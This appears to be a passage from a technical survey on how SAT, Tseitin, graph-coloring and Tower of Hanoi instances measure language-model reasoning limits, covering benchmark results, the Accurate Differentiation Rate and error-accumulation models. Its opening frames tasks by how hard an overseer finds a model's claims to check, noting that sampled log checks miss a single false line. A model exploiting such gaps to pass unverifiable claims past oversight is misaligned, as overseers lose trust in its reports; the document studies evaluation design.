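An overseer also can't check a log reliably by sampling its lines. A false UNSAT claim has no valid refutation, but its log may contain only one bad line. An overseer who checks a random 1% of the lines will miss that line 99% of the time.

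### Sorting tasks by solving cost and checking cost

The tasks a generator can pose differ in how much work they take to solve and to check, and the work of checking depends on what the solver supplies along with its answer.

| Task | Cost of solving | Supporting evidence | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted SAT | Low to exponential, depending on the settings | An assignment | One pass through the clauses |
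| Random UNSAT at fixed density | Exponential for resolution-based solvers | A refutation | Exponential in resolution |
| Tseitin on an expander | Exponential in resolution, polynomial with parity equations | A refutation or a parity sum | Exponential in resolution, one pass for the sum |
| Claim of optimality | Often exponential | A solution and a refutation of anything better | Low for the solution, often exponential for the refutation |
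| Counting solutions | At least as high as deciding SAT | No short certificate known in general | Often as high as counting again |
| Quantified formula | Generally higher than for SAT | A strategy | May require a refutation of its own |

For planted SAT, the overseer should check the assignment against the clauses rather than the planted solution, since the formula may have many other solutions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about tasks such as producing a graph with a cycle, where testing the answer directly can be simpler than matching it to a reference.

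Verifying that an answer is optimal takes one easy check and one hard one. Suppose a solver reports that eight is the fewest trucks that can make a set of deliveries. Anyone can confirm that eight are enough by checking an eight-truck schedule. Showing that seven are too few requires a proof that a formula describing all valid seven-truck schedules has no solution.

Planting a solution can make the answer easier to check. For the frustrated-loop problems built for annealing hardware, the list of loops is a short proof that the planted assignment is optimal. A tester can give the overseer this list or withhold it, which changes how hard the answer is to check without changing the problem.

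Checking a count means confirming that the listed solutions work and that there are no others. A sparse formula with 80 variables can have more than 10^19 solutions, far too many to list. The problem's structure makes some counts easy. For example, a solvable system of parity equations with n variables and r independent equations has exactly 2^(n−r) solutions.

Solving a quantified formula means deciding, for example, whether for every choice of some variables there are values of the others that satisfy all the clauses. Proving a "yes" answer requires a strategy that gives those values for each choice, and 30 freely chosen variables allow over a billion choices. A solver may be able to state its strategy as a compact rule, but confirming that no choice makes the rule fail is itself an UNSAT problem. Refutation length is also harder to predict for these formulas, because the relation between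 length and width no longer holds in their resolution systems, as Beyersdorff, Chew and colleagues found.

### Which checking costs a tester can adjust

Random UNSAT formulas offer the most direct control over how much work checking takes. Adding variables at a fixed density lengthens the shortest resolution refutation exponentially, and raising the density at a fixed size shortens it. A tester can measure the effect on each formula from the solver's log, which gains roughly one learned clause per conflict. The solver may have missed a much shorter refutation, so the log gives only an upper limit on the work needed to check the answer.

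With Tseitin formulas, the tester can change the refutation length by changing the graph, while size and density stay almost constant. The tester could also vary community structure, where variables form groups and many clauses stay within one group. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that unsatisfiable formulas from one such generator still need exponentially long resolution refutations when the number of communities is not too large. For optimality claims, the tester's controls are the problem size and any certificate the generator can supply.

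With planted SAT, a tester can make the solution extremely hard to find while the time needed to check it grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. Counting and quantified problems also get harder with size, but without a good way to predict certificate length, a tester has less control over how hard their answers are to check.

These settings control how much work a complete check takes with a stated method. An overseer may know a shortcut, as with parity, or may accept an answer without completing the check, so researchers have to measure its error rate separately.

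## How language models score as instances get larger and denser

Language models solve small puzzles from these generators and fail on large ones. The effect of density is less clear. In one experiment, models did worst near the satisfiability threshold, as backtracking solvers do. In another, most models kept getting worse as density rose past the threshold. The detailed curves are for models released by 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ability. The few scores from late 2026 are mostly higher.

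### Density with ten variables or fewer

In early 2025, Hazra and colleagues tested models on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables and densities from 1 to 11. They posed the formulas in two ways. The plain version listed the clauses as numbers. The menu version described a group ordering food, with a dish for each variable and a person for each clause. A person is happy if the group orders at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The model had to list what to order and what to leave out, or return two empty lists if no choice would please everyone.

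On the menu task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 scored well at low and high densities but only about 10% in the hard region, the middle range where some formulas are SAT and others UNSAT. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored higher in the hard region than the others did at low and high densities. The trend was similar when the models only had to say whether a solution existed.

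Guessing can also produce this pattern, which resembles the easy-hard-easy pattern of a backtracking solver. For example, a program might try 20 random assignments on a ten-variable formula and report "no solution" if none works. At density 1, a random assignment satisfies all ten clauses with probability 26%, so the program almost always finds a solution. At density 10, fewer than two formulas in a thousand have a solution, so its default answer is almost always right. At density 4.3, a formula has on average about 3.3 solutions among 1,024 assignments, and the program finds one at most 6% of the time, so it does badly.

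Most of the models behaved a little like this program. On SAT formulas, their accuracy rose with the share of assignments that were solutions, in both the easy and hard regions. R1's accuracy barely depended on that share, which is better evidence that it was searching than its high score is. Hazra and colleagues found backtracking, forced values and rules for choosing the next variable in R1's written reasoning. They also found clerical errors, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses or treating a variable as still set after undoing that choice. R1 often stopped before it had tried every branch. Its reasoning grew longer as density rose and stayed long well past the threshold, even though a backtracking solver's work falls there.

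### Density with 75 variables

Zhang and colleagues published a larger test in July 2026, on 12 models from 2025 and earlier. They generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5, and asked the models whether each formula was satisfiable and, if so, for a satisfying assignment. Most models got nearly everything right at 3.5 and almost nothing right from 5.0 upward, with no recovery at high density. GPT-5 and o1 stayed well above the rest.

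Most models answered SAT regardless of density. Their accuracy therefore tracked the share of formulas that were SAT, which was all 320 at density 3.5 and close to none at 5.5. GPT-5 answered SAT less often as density rose, but its answers shifted at higher densities and more gradually than the correct answers did.

Zhang and colleagues also asked each model how many branches and conflicts it had gone through. These counts did not peak near the threshold either, but they are weak evidence of how the model searched, because the reported numbers may not match what it did.

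| | Hazra and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | at most 10 | 75 |
| Densities | 1 to 11 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| Formulas | about 5,000 | 1,600 |
| What counted as correct | A valid assignment, or "no solution" (main task) | The verdict |
| Most models' accuracy as density rises | High, low, high | High, then close to zero |

Size explains part of the disagreement. With ten variables, a model may find a solution by chance or write out a contradiction in full. With 75 variables, there are about 4 × 10^22 assignments, so a model is unlikely to do either without a systematic search.

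The scoring method matters at least as much. At low density, a model that always answers SAT gets nearly full marks if only its verdicts are scored, but none if it must also give a satisfying assignment and can't produce one. The share of satisfiable formulas falls from nearly all well below the threshold to almost none well above it, so the model's verdict accuracy can collapse without any change in its behavior.

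Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may score well at high density because they label long formulas UNSAT. But length alone can't be the cue, because most models still labeled 75-variable formulas at density 5.5 SAT. Such formulas have about 412 clauses, nearly four times as many as the longest in Hazra's set.

Neither experiment shows whether models have a hardness peak of their own. Verma points out that density and solver work change together near the threshold. Separating their effects requires formulas of the same density that take different amounts of solver work.

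### The Accurate Differentiation Rate

To remove the advantage of a fixed answer, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one SAT and one UNSAT. They started from an UNSAT formula and edited it until it became SAT, by negating one entry, replacing an entry with another variable or deleting a clause. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs on which a model gets both verdicts right. For M pairs,

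$$\mathrm{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i B_i,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the model labels the SAT formula in pair i correctly and 0 if it does not, and $B_i$ does the same for the UNSAT formula. If $r_S$ and $r_U$ are the model's accuracies on the SAT and UNSAT formulas, then

$$\max(0,\; r_S + r_U - 1) \;\le\; \mathrm{ADR} \;\le\; \min(r_S, r_U) \;\le\; \frac{r_S + r_U}{2}.$$

The last quantity is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of the SAT formulas and 80% of the UNSAT ones right. It errs on at most 10% + 20% = 30% of the pairs, so its ADR is at least 70%. Its ADR can't exceed 80%, because a pair counts as a success only if the model gets the UNSAT formula right.

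A model that always answers SAT has $r_S = 1$ and $r_U = 0$. Its accuracy is 50%, but its ADR is zero because it gets one formula in every pair wrong. A model that guesses SAT with probability q, regardless of the formula, has an expected ADR of $q(1-q)$, which is 25% when q is 0.5 and 16% when q is 0.8. A low ADR above zero is therefore not evidence of reasoning. The non-reasoning models typically scored below 20% on formulas with 25 or more variables, and guessing with a bias toward SAT would also produce such scores.

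GPT-5 reached an ADR of 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables. The 95% confidence interval, based on 70 pairs, is about 0.68 to 0.87, so the model was clearly distinguishing the formulas. With 50 variables its ADR was 0.35, but only about a fifth of the runs finished before the time limit. Both runs therefore finished in at most a fifth of the pairs, so the 0.35 must cover only those pairs. If unfinished runs counted as failures, the ADR would be at most 0.07.

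The 0.35 is also very imprecise. If this test used 70 pairs like the others, at most 14 of them had both verdicts. A rate of 35% on 14 pairs is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%, which includes the 25% that coin flips would give. The reliable finding is that GPT-5 usually failed to answer within the time limit.

The same method gave higher scores on 2-SAT, which a classical solver can always solve quickly. GPT-5 scored well up to 50 variables, the largest size tested, while Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair with more than ten variables because it kept answering "SAT".

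GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 to about 0.27 when the 25-variable 3-SAT pairs were rewritten as vertex cover problems, where the task is to find a small set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. The standard translation uses two nodes per variable and three per clause, so each of these formulas becomes a graph with more than 300 nodes. A limit measured in variables therefore applies only to the problem format used in the test.

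ADR sometimes adds little to the two separate accuracies. On pairs of graph-coloring instances of size 30, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 0.60. It got 76% of the colorable instances right, which implies that it got about 78% of the uncolorable ones right. Multiplying these two accuracies gives 0.59, close to the ADR, so its success on one member of a pair was almost unrelated to its success on the other. A tester should still report both accuracies, since they show whether a model is biased toward one answer.

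### How typical the paired formulas are

To get UNSAT formulas, Zhang and colleagues generated formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0, below the threshold, and discarded the SAT ones. This prevented models from using density to guess the answer, but it also selected unusual formulas.

UNSAT formulas are fairly common at these densities with five or ten variables. With 75 variables, all 320 formulas tested earlier at density 3.5 were SAT, so probably less than 1% are UNSAT, and that share shrinks as formulas grow. The selection therefore becomes stricter with size, so part of the drop in ADR could come from the changing mix of formulas.

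A low-density formula may be UNSAT because unusually many of its clauses share a few variables. Its refutation could then be shorter than that of a typical UNSAT formula near the threshold, which would make the formula easier for a solver and perhaps for a model that finds those clauses.

Its SAT partner is also unusual, because all its solutions agree on the values of three variables. If changing one clause makes an UNSAT formula SAT, every solution of the new formula must violate the original clause, since otherwise it would also solve the original formula. Only one setting of the clause's three variables violates it. An ordinary formula with 75 variables at density 3.5 has more than 20 million solutions on average and usually no such restriction, so the edited formula is probably harder to solve.

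ADR is still a fair test of whether a model can tell these particular formulas apart. To check how much the selection matters, a tester could repeat the experiment near the threshold, where UNSAT formulas are common, and report a solver's conflict count for both formulas in each pair. It is best to avoid deleting clauses, because that leaves the SAT formula one clause shorter than its partner.

### NPPC: more variables at the same density

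The NPPC benchmark keeps the density of its 3-SAT instances at 1, which isolates the effect of size. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested ten models on 12 of its 25 problems, with 90 new instances at each of ten difficulty levels. They calibrated the levels so that models solved over 90% of instances at the lowest level and under 10% at the highest.

On 3-SAT, most of the models available through online services fell from scores of at least 80% to nearly zero. DeepSeek R1 declined most slowly, but still solved no more than 15% of formulas with 80 variables.

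Formulas this sparse need hardly any search, so search can't explain the decline, but small errors that add up over a long input might. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple approximation in which a model satisfies each clause independently with probability p, and so satisfies all m clauses with probability $p^m$. A score of 15% on 80 clauses corresponds to p = 97.7%, so a model could handle nearly every clause correctly and still fail on most formulas. Real clauses share variables and a model can recheck its work, so the figure is only a rough guide.

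The level numbers mean little outside this test. Yang and colleagues calibrated them on model success, so level 10 marks what models of early 2025 could rarely do, and it is not necessarily equally hard across problems. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than half of the level-10 instances of one problem, finding the shortest string that contains every string in a given set, even though those prompts exceeded 50,000 tokens. The number of variables or nodes is a better scale because its meaning doesn't change as models improve.

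As difficulty increased, models such as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens at first and then fewer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the same decline in token use on other puzzles, along with a collapse in accuracy. In transcripts of R1's failures, Yang and colleagues found it skipping a check as too time-consuming, making an "educated guess" and borrowing from the worked example in the prompt. A model that stops with tokens left may not have reached the limit of its ability.

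The test's token limit cut other models short. QwQ-32B often reached a limit of 7,500 tokens before it finished reasoning, and the benchmark recorded these runs as formatting errors. A tester needs to log how many tokens each run used and how it ended, because a score of zero can come from a wrong answer, an early guess or a limit the tester chose.

### SATBench and scores from late 2026

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn 2,100 formulas into stories, such as musicians deciding which genres to perform. Puzzles with 4 to 19 clauses count as easy, those with 20 to 30 as medium and those with 31 to 50 as hard. The formulas average 35.8 variables and only 20.6 clauses. A random 3-SAT formula that sparse would almost always be satisfiable, but the 3-SAT threshold doesn't apply to SATBench because it includes shorter clauses, some with a single entry, which can contradict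 one another quickly.

The results for hard puzzles show how an average can hide a bias:

| Model, tested in 2025 | SAT puzzles | UNSAT puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| Mean of all 22 models | 67.3% | 39.3% | 53.3% |

GPT-4o was right on 81% of the SAT puzzles and 19% of the UNSAT puzzles, which is what a model would get by labeling 81% of all the puzzles SAT at random. R1 and o4-mini had almost the same average accuracy, but one favored SAT answers and the other favored UNSAT.

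Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the reasoning behind correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of all SAT puzzles but supported it with a valid assignment on only 46.1%. For o4-mini, the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%. In a human check, GPT-4o's judgments were accurate in 93% of cases. Its main error was missing part of a valid assignment, so the true rates of valid assignments may be slightly higher.

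*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) scores verdicts and witnesses separately for the same reason. In its tests, Llama 3.3 70B classified 88.3% of UNSAT instances as SAT.

More recent models score close to the maximum on SATBench. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026) reported 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.0% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores are for a subset of 525 puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable with o4-mini's 89.4% on the full set in 2025. Sun and Meel also trained a small model on other SATBench puzzles and gave it a solver, and it scored 97.2%. Without this training, the same model scored 14.1%, far below guessing, because fewer than a fifth of its responses contained a readable answer.

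Sun and Meel also tested these models on 1,901 puzzles from Enigmata, which requires a full solution instead of a verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.9%. The puzzles also differ from SATBench's, so the stricter format may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

The difficulty labels still matched the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna, which fell from 78.2% on easy puzzles to 67.1% on hard ones, but not those of Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 72.0% on easy puzzles and 73.2% on hard ones. Neither test establishes a size limit for these models. To find one, a tester would have to generate larger instances until the models failed.

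### Graph coloring and invented edges

When reasoning models made mistakes on graph coloring in 2025 tests, they tended to declare solvable puzzles impossible. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) used graphs with four to eight nodes and two to four colors. It posed the same graphs as mathematics problems and as everyday ones, such as choosing shirts for friends who do not want to wear the same color.

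Each colorable graph was rated by how often a simple program could color it one node at a time without backtracking. With eight nodes and four colors, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all failed on more than 60% of the graphs where this program succeeded less than 90% of the time. The reasoning models did much better. On the graphs where the program failed more than half the time, o1-mini got about 16% wrong when the problem was worded mathematically, and DeepSeek R1 about 10.5%. No model was perfect, even with four nodes and two colors.

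The reasoning models made more errors on graphs that needed backtracking because those graphs were denser. Heyman and Zylberberg had first attributed the errors to a weakness at exploring alternatives, but the graphs that needed backtracking also had more edges. In a follow-up, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), they compared graphs with the same number of edges, either 19 or 20. Both o1-mini and R1 tended to make fewer errors on the graphs that were harder for the simple program.

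The follow-up also tested newer models on 500 graphs with eight nodes and four colors. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors when the problems were worded mathematically, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colorable graphs wrong. For almost every model, most errors were claims that a colorable graph had no coloring.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes referred to edges that were not in the prompt. One extra edge can make a coloring impossible, which may explain some of the models' false claims of impossibility. For R1 in the mathematical wording, 33 of 39 such claims would have been true if the invented edges had existed. The same was true of 15 of 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the friends wording, but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the mathematical wording, so that model had other problems as well.

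Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg used a generator to test whether invented edges cause wrong answers. The models most often invented edges between the highest-numbered nodes, especially nodes 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg generated 400 colorable graphs that had no edge between nodes 6 and 7 but would become uncolorable if one were added. For comparison, they generated 400 other colorable graphs with the same numbers of edges. Almost every model made more errors on the first set. This result depends only on the models' final answers and is strong evidence that invented edges cause errors.

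The problem persisted on larger graphs. With 12 nodes and six colors, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort got up to a few percent wrong, compared with almost none at eight nodes. The problem also predates reasoning models. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 criticized colorings by picking two nodes of the same color and wrongly claiming that an edge joined them.

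A model's score can fall on larger instances because it misreads the puzzle or because its search fails. Testers can distinguish these causes by asking the model to list the constraints on a given node or variable before it starts solving.

### Turning a curve into a limit

A tester can express a model's limit as one number by fixing the density, measuring success at several sizes and finding the size at which the model succeeds half the time. The best task for this is finding a satisfying assignment for formulas the tester knows to be SAT, because guessing almost never succeeds unless the formula is tiny or very sparse. If the model instead has to classify an even mix of formulas as SAT or UNSAT, the equivalent midpoint is 75% accuracy, halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and a perfect score.

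A common choice for the fit is an S-shaped logistic curve,

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(n - n_{50})/w}},$$

where P(n) is the success rate with n variables, $n_{50}$ is the size at which it reaches 50%, and w describes how gradual the decline is. If errors accumulate independently clause by clause, the rate is instead $p^{\alpha n}$ at density α, which gives

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\alpha \ln p}.$$

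At density 4.27, a model that satisfies each clause with probability 99% would have a limit of about 16 variables, and one that does so with probability 99.9% would have a limit of about 162. This curve falls from the start, whereas the logistic curve can stay flat before it drops, so a tester should check which shape the data follow.

GPT-5's estimated limit, the number of variables at which its ADR falls to 0.5, depends on how unfinished runs are treated. A logistic curve through its scores of 0.79 at 25 variables and 0.35 at 50 puts the limit at about 42 variables. Counting unfinished runs as failures lowers the ADR at 50 variables to 0.07 and the limit to about 33. The margin of error on the 0.35 extends above 0.5, so the finished runs alone don't rule out a limit beyond 50 variables. Two points are also too few to check the shape of the curve.

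The error in $n_{50}$ depends on the number of instances and the steepness of the curve. With 100 instances and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is five percentage points. GPT-5's ADR fell by about 1.8 points per added variable between 25 and 50 variables. On a curve that steep, five points correspond to about three variables, so an estimate of $n_{50}$ from one size would have a 95% margin of error of nearly six variables either way. Fitting the curve to results from several sizes narrows that margin.

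To calculate an error range for the whole fit, a tester can repeatedly resample the tested instances with replacement, refit the curve each time, and take the middle 95% of the resulting $n_{50}$ values. The tester should keep repeated answers to the same puzzle together when resampling, because those answers aren't independent. In the follow-up coloring tests, Heyman and Zylberberg sometimes got word-for-word identical responses from repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini.

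A report of the result should state the density, the puzzle's wording, the model's date and version, the token and time limits, and whether the model could run code, because changing any of these can change the measured limit. NPPC's design, with 90 instances at each of ten sizes, would support such a fit for 3-SAT, but only at a density of 1. Finding the limit near the threshold would require separate measurements.

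## Whether models fail where solvers struggle

Testers who take formulas from a classical solver's hardness peak usually assume those formulas will also be hard for a language model. Comparing random formulas at different densities can't test this assumption, because density and solver work rise together toward the satisfiability threshold. A fair test needs formulas that look much alike but take a solver very different amounts of work.

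### Similar formulas, different solver work

For this purpose, Verma used two families of UNSAT Tseitin formulas, the parity puzzles on graphs. One family used random graphs in which every node has three neighbors. These graphs are almost always expanders, which make resolution refutations exponentially long. The other used ladder-shaped graphs, whose formulas have short refutations.

The two families are close in size and density. A ladder formula has two fewer variables and eight fewer clauses than its expander partner. At the sizes that the models saw, its density was between 2.4 and 2.55, compared with 2.67 for the expander. No clause in either family has more than three entries. The work that the solver Glucose needed was nevertheless very different, especially on larger formulas:

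| Variables in the expander formula | Median conflicts, expander | Median conflicts, ladder | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 51.4 |

Five other clause-learning solvers also found the larger expander formulas harder, by a factor of at least seven from 36 variables upward.

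Verma then gave each of three models 243 formulas and asked whether each formula was SAT or UNSAT. The set contained 60 expander formulas, 60 ladder formulas, 60 random UNSAT formulas at a density of about 6, 60 random SAT formulas at a density of about 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. If solver hardness carried over to models, the models would do better on ladders than on expanders.

| Verdicts correct | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
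|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAT | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random UNSAT | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (three formulas) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander, in points | +20 | −32 | +17 |

Two models did better on ladders and one did much worse. The pooled gap was only +1.7 points, well within chance, but it averages two sizable effects in opposite directions. With 60 formulas per family, each model's gap has a margin of error of about 16 or 17 points, so the gaps for the two Llama models are unlikely to be due to chance. The graph's shape apparently affected those two models' answers, but not consistently in the direction it affects a solver's work.

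Model accuracy on the other families doesn't follow solver work either. Random UNSAT formulas at density 6 were the easiest UNSAT formulas for Glucose at most sizes, but the models got almost all of them wrong. Across all the UNSAT formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right when Glucose had run into more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15). If models failed where solvers struggle, this correlation would be negative.

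The test is weaker than the 51-fold difference suggests. That figure comes from formulas with 60 variables, but the largest expander formulas in the models' test had 24, and at that size the difference was less than fourfold. Verma kept the formulas small because accuracy approaches its floor on larger ones.

No model got more than 53% of either Tseitin family right, and a coin flip would get 50%. Every formula in both families was UNSAT, so a model's accuracy on them is how often it answered "UNSAT". A model that could solve neither family could still score higher on one if something about that family's text made it answer "UNSAT" more often. Verma asked only for verdicts, so a correct "SAT" could also be a guess.

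Verma tested no frontier reasoning model. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no readable verdict on 78% of the formulas, and Verma left it out of the main analysis. The results are good evidence against assuming that formulas that are hard for solvers are also hard for models. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can solve these formulas, since the expanders might well be harder for such a model.

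In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) also gave Tseitin formulas to language models. They found that families with the same number of clauses but different structures could differ substantially in difficulty, and that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias toward one verdict. Verma notes that the number of variables, the input length and the clause width still varied between their families. Both studies found that clause count alone doesn't predict how well a model will do. Jiang and Cai propose refutation length as a better guide, but Verma's more closely matched comparison gives this little support, at least for small formulas and the three models tested.

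### Renaming the variables

Verma's second experiment changed how a formula looked without changing the problem. It used pigeonhole formulas with three to seven holes. For each size, Verma kept one formula in its standard layout and made 15 copies of it, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the entries within them. Each copy has the same verdict as the original and a shortest refutation of the same length.

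Llama 3.3 gave the right verdict on all five standard formulas but on only 5 of the 75 copies. Its accuracy fell by at least 87 percentage points at every size, and by 93 on average. Llama 4 was right on none of the standard formulas and on 5 of the copies. Five underlying formulas are too few for a conventional significance test on the direction of the change, but the size of Llama 3.3's drop leaves little doubt that it was relying on the layout.

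Llama 3.3 may have recognized pigeonhole formulas as a well-known example from its training data. To test this, Verma built satisfiable formulas that resemble them. A model that associated the pattern with "UNSAT" would get most of these wrong. Llama 3.3 labeled 19% of them UNSAT, compared with 2% of random SAT formulas of the same size and density. Recognizing the pattern could therefore explain part of its behavior, but probably not all.

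Llama 3.3 scored 100% on pigeonhole formulas in the accuracy table, but it no longer does once the variables are renumbered. The original score is therefore weak evidence of skill at a problem that is hard for solvers.

### Tokens spent on easy and hard formulas

A model might write longer responses to formulas with long refutations even if its verdicts were no better, so Verma compared the number of tokens in the models' responses. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders. Llama 4 used fewer on expanders, about 1,220 compared with 1,390 on ladders, and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference.

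Verma also ran a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. It used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, although expanders take solvers more work. With twice the token limit and larger formulas, it used more tokens on expanders (19,976 compared with 17,889), but the difference could have been due to chance.

Nemotron used the most tokens on the random UNSAT formulas, which were easy for Glucose. With the lower token limit, it gave a verdict on 28 of these formulas and ran out of tokens on all 28. This may be because the formulas are longer. At density 6, a formula with 24 variables has 144 clauses, while an expander formula with 24 variables has 64. The extra clauses help a solver, but a model has to read them and keep track of them.

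These counts don't establish that the models used their tokens badly. Testing this would require running the same model on the same formula with different amounts of effort and measuring how much each increase helped.

### Failures on problems that need no search

2-SAT formulas provide another way to separate the two kinds of difficulty, because all of them are easy for a classical solver. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani and colleagues built several families of 2-SAT formulas with different structures. They explain in their conference slides that they chose 2-SAT because the computational hardness of the search can't be the reason a model fails on it.

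In one UNSAT family, a chain of implications leads from some variable being true to its being false and back again. The SAT families work as follows:

- **Linked variables:** A few variables are free, and every other variable must equal one of them or its opposite. To solve the formula, choose values for the free variables and copy or flip them.
- **Forced values:** Pairs of clauses such as "x or a" and "x or not a" fix some variables, and the remaining clauses are satisfied by making all the other variables true, or all of them false.
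- **Two halves:** One half of the formula favors true values, the other favors false values, and a single clause connects them.

The results below are for the two strongest models tested, on formulas with 50 clauses. Each percentage is based on ten formulas, each worded six ways.

| Family | Qwen3-Next 80B: verdict / valid assignment | GPT-OSS-120B: verdict / valid assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory chains (UNSAT) | 82% / – | 57% / – |
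| Linked variables | 98% / 8% | 100% / 8% |
| Forced values | 100% / 77% | 100% / 98% |
| Two halves | 100% / 62% | 100% / 83% |

All four families are trivial for a solver and have the same number of clauses, yet GPT-OSS-120B found valid assignments for 98% of the formulas in one family and 8% in another. None of its responses hit the token limit, so truncation can't explain the difference. The model called every formula in both families satisfiable, so the difference doesn't appear in its verdicts.

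Some changes had the opposite effect on the models from the one they would have on a search. Each extra free variable in the linked family doubles the number of solutions, which should make one easier to find, but the models did worse as the share of free variables rose. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that the models rely on simplifying groups of linked variables early, which works best when a few variables determine many others.

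Several changes that leave the logic alone also mattered:

- Adding 25 irrelevant clauses to a formula with 75 lowered accuracy in the forced-value and two-halves families.
- Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in every family. It helped with linked variables and hurt with forced values.
- A formula made of two independent copies of the same 50 clauses was about as hard as one with 100 distinct clauses. The models rarely noticed the repetition.
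- Six fixed sentence patterns gave similar results, but turning the clauses into short detective, spy or heist stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

The number of clauses still had the largest overall effect. On contradictory chains, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92% with five clauses to 40% with 100. A longer chain requires more correct steps in a row but no more guessing.

### Length as a rival explanation

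The Tower of Hanoi requires even less search and has much longer answers. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom, and the task is to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple rule gives every move. On every other turn, the smallest disk moves to the next peg in a fixed direction. On the turns in between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The shortest solution for n disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks take 1,023.

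If errors accumulate independently, as in the clause-by-clause estimate for formulas, a model that makes each move correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake completes t moves with probability $p^t$. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the whole ten-disk solution is right only 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s:

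$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If the target success rate s is one half, a model that is 99.9% accurate per step can complete about 693 steps, and one that is 99.99% accurate can complete about 6,930. A small gain in accuracy can therefore increase the length tenfold. The same gain looks modest on the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a tenfold increase adds only about three disks.

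| Disks | Moves | Whole solution right at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost never | 2% | 66% |

A plot of success against the number of disks thus shows a sudden collapse even if the model's accuracy per move never changes.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported such a collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure, not just finding one, and lacked reasoning abilities that generalize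 to larger problems.

A constant error rate per move fits some of the results. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy predicts about 3% success with nine disks, where R1's success rate did collapse.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit all of the results. With a constant rate, the first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi would tend to come after the same number of moves however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It must have either made more errors per move on the larger puzzle or approached it differently.

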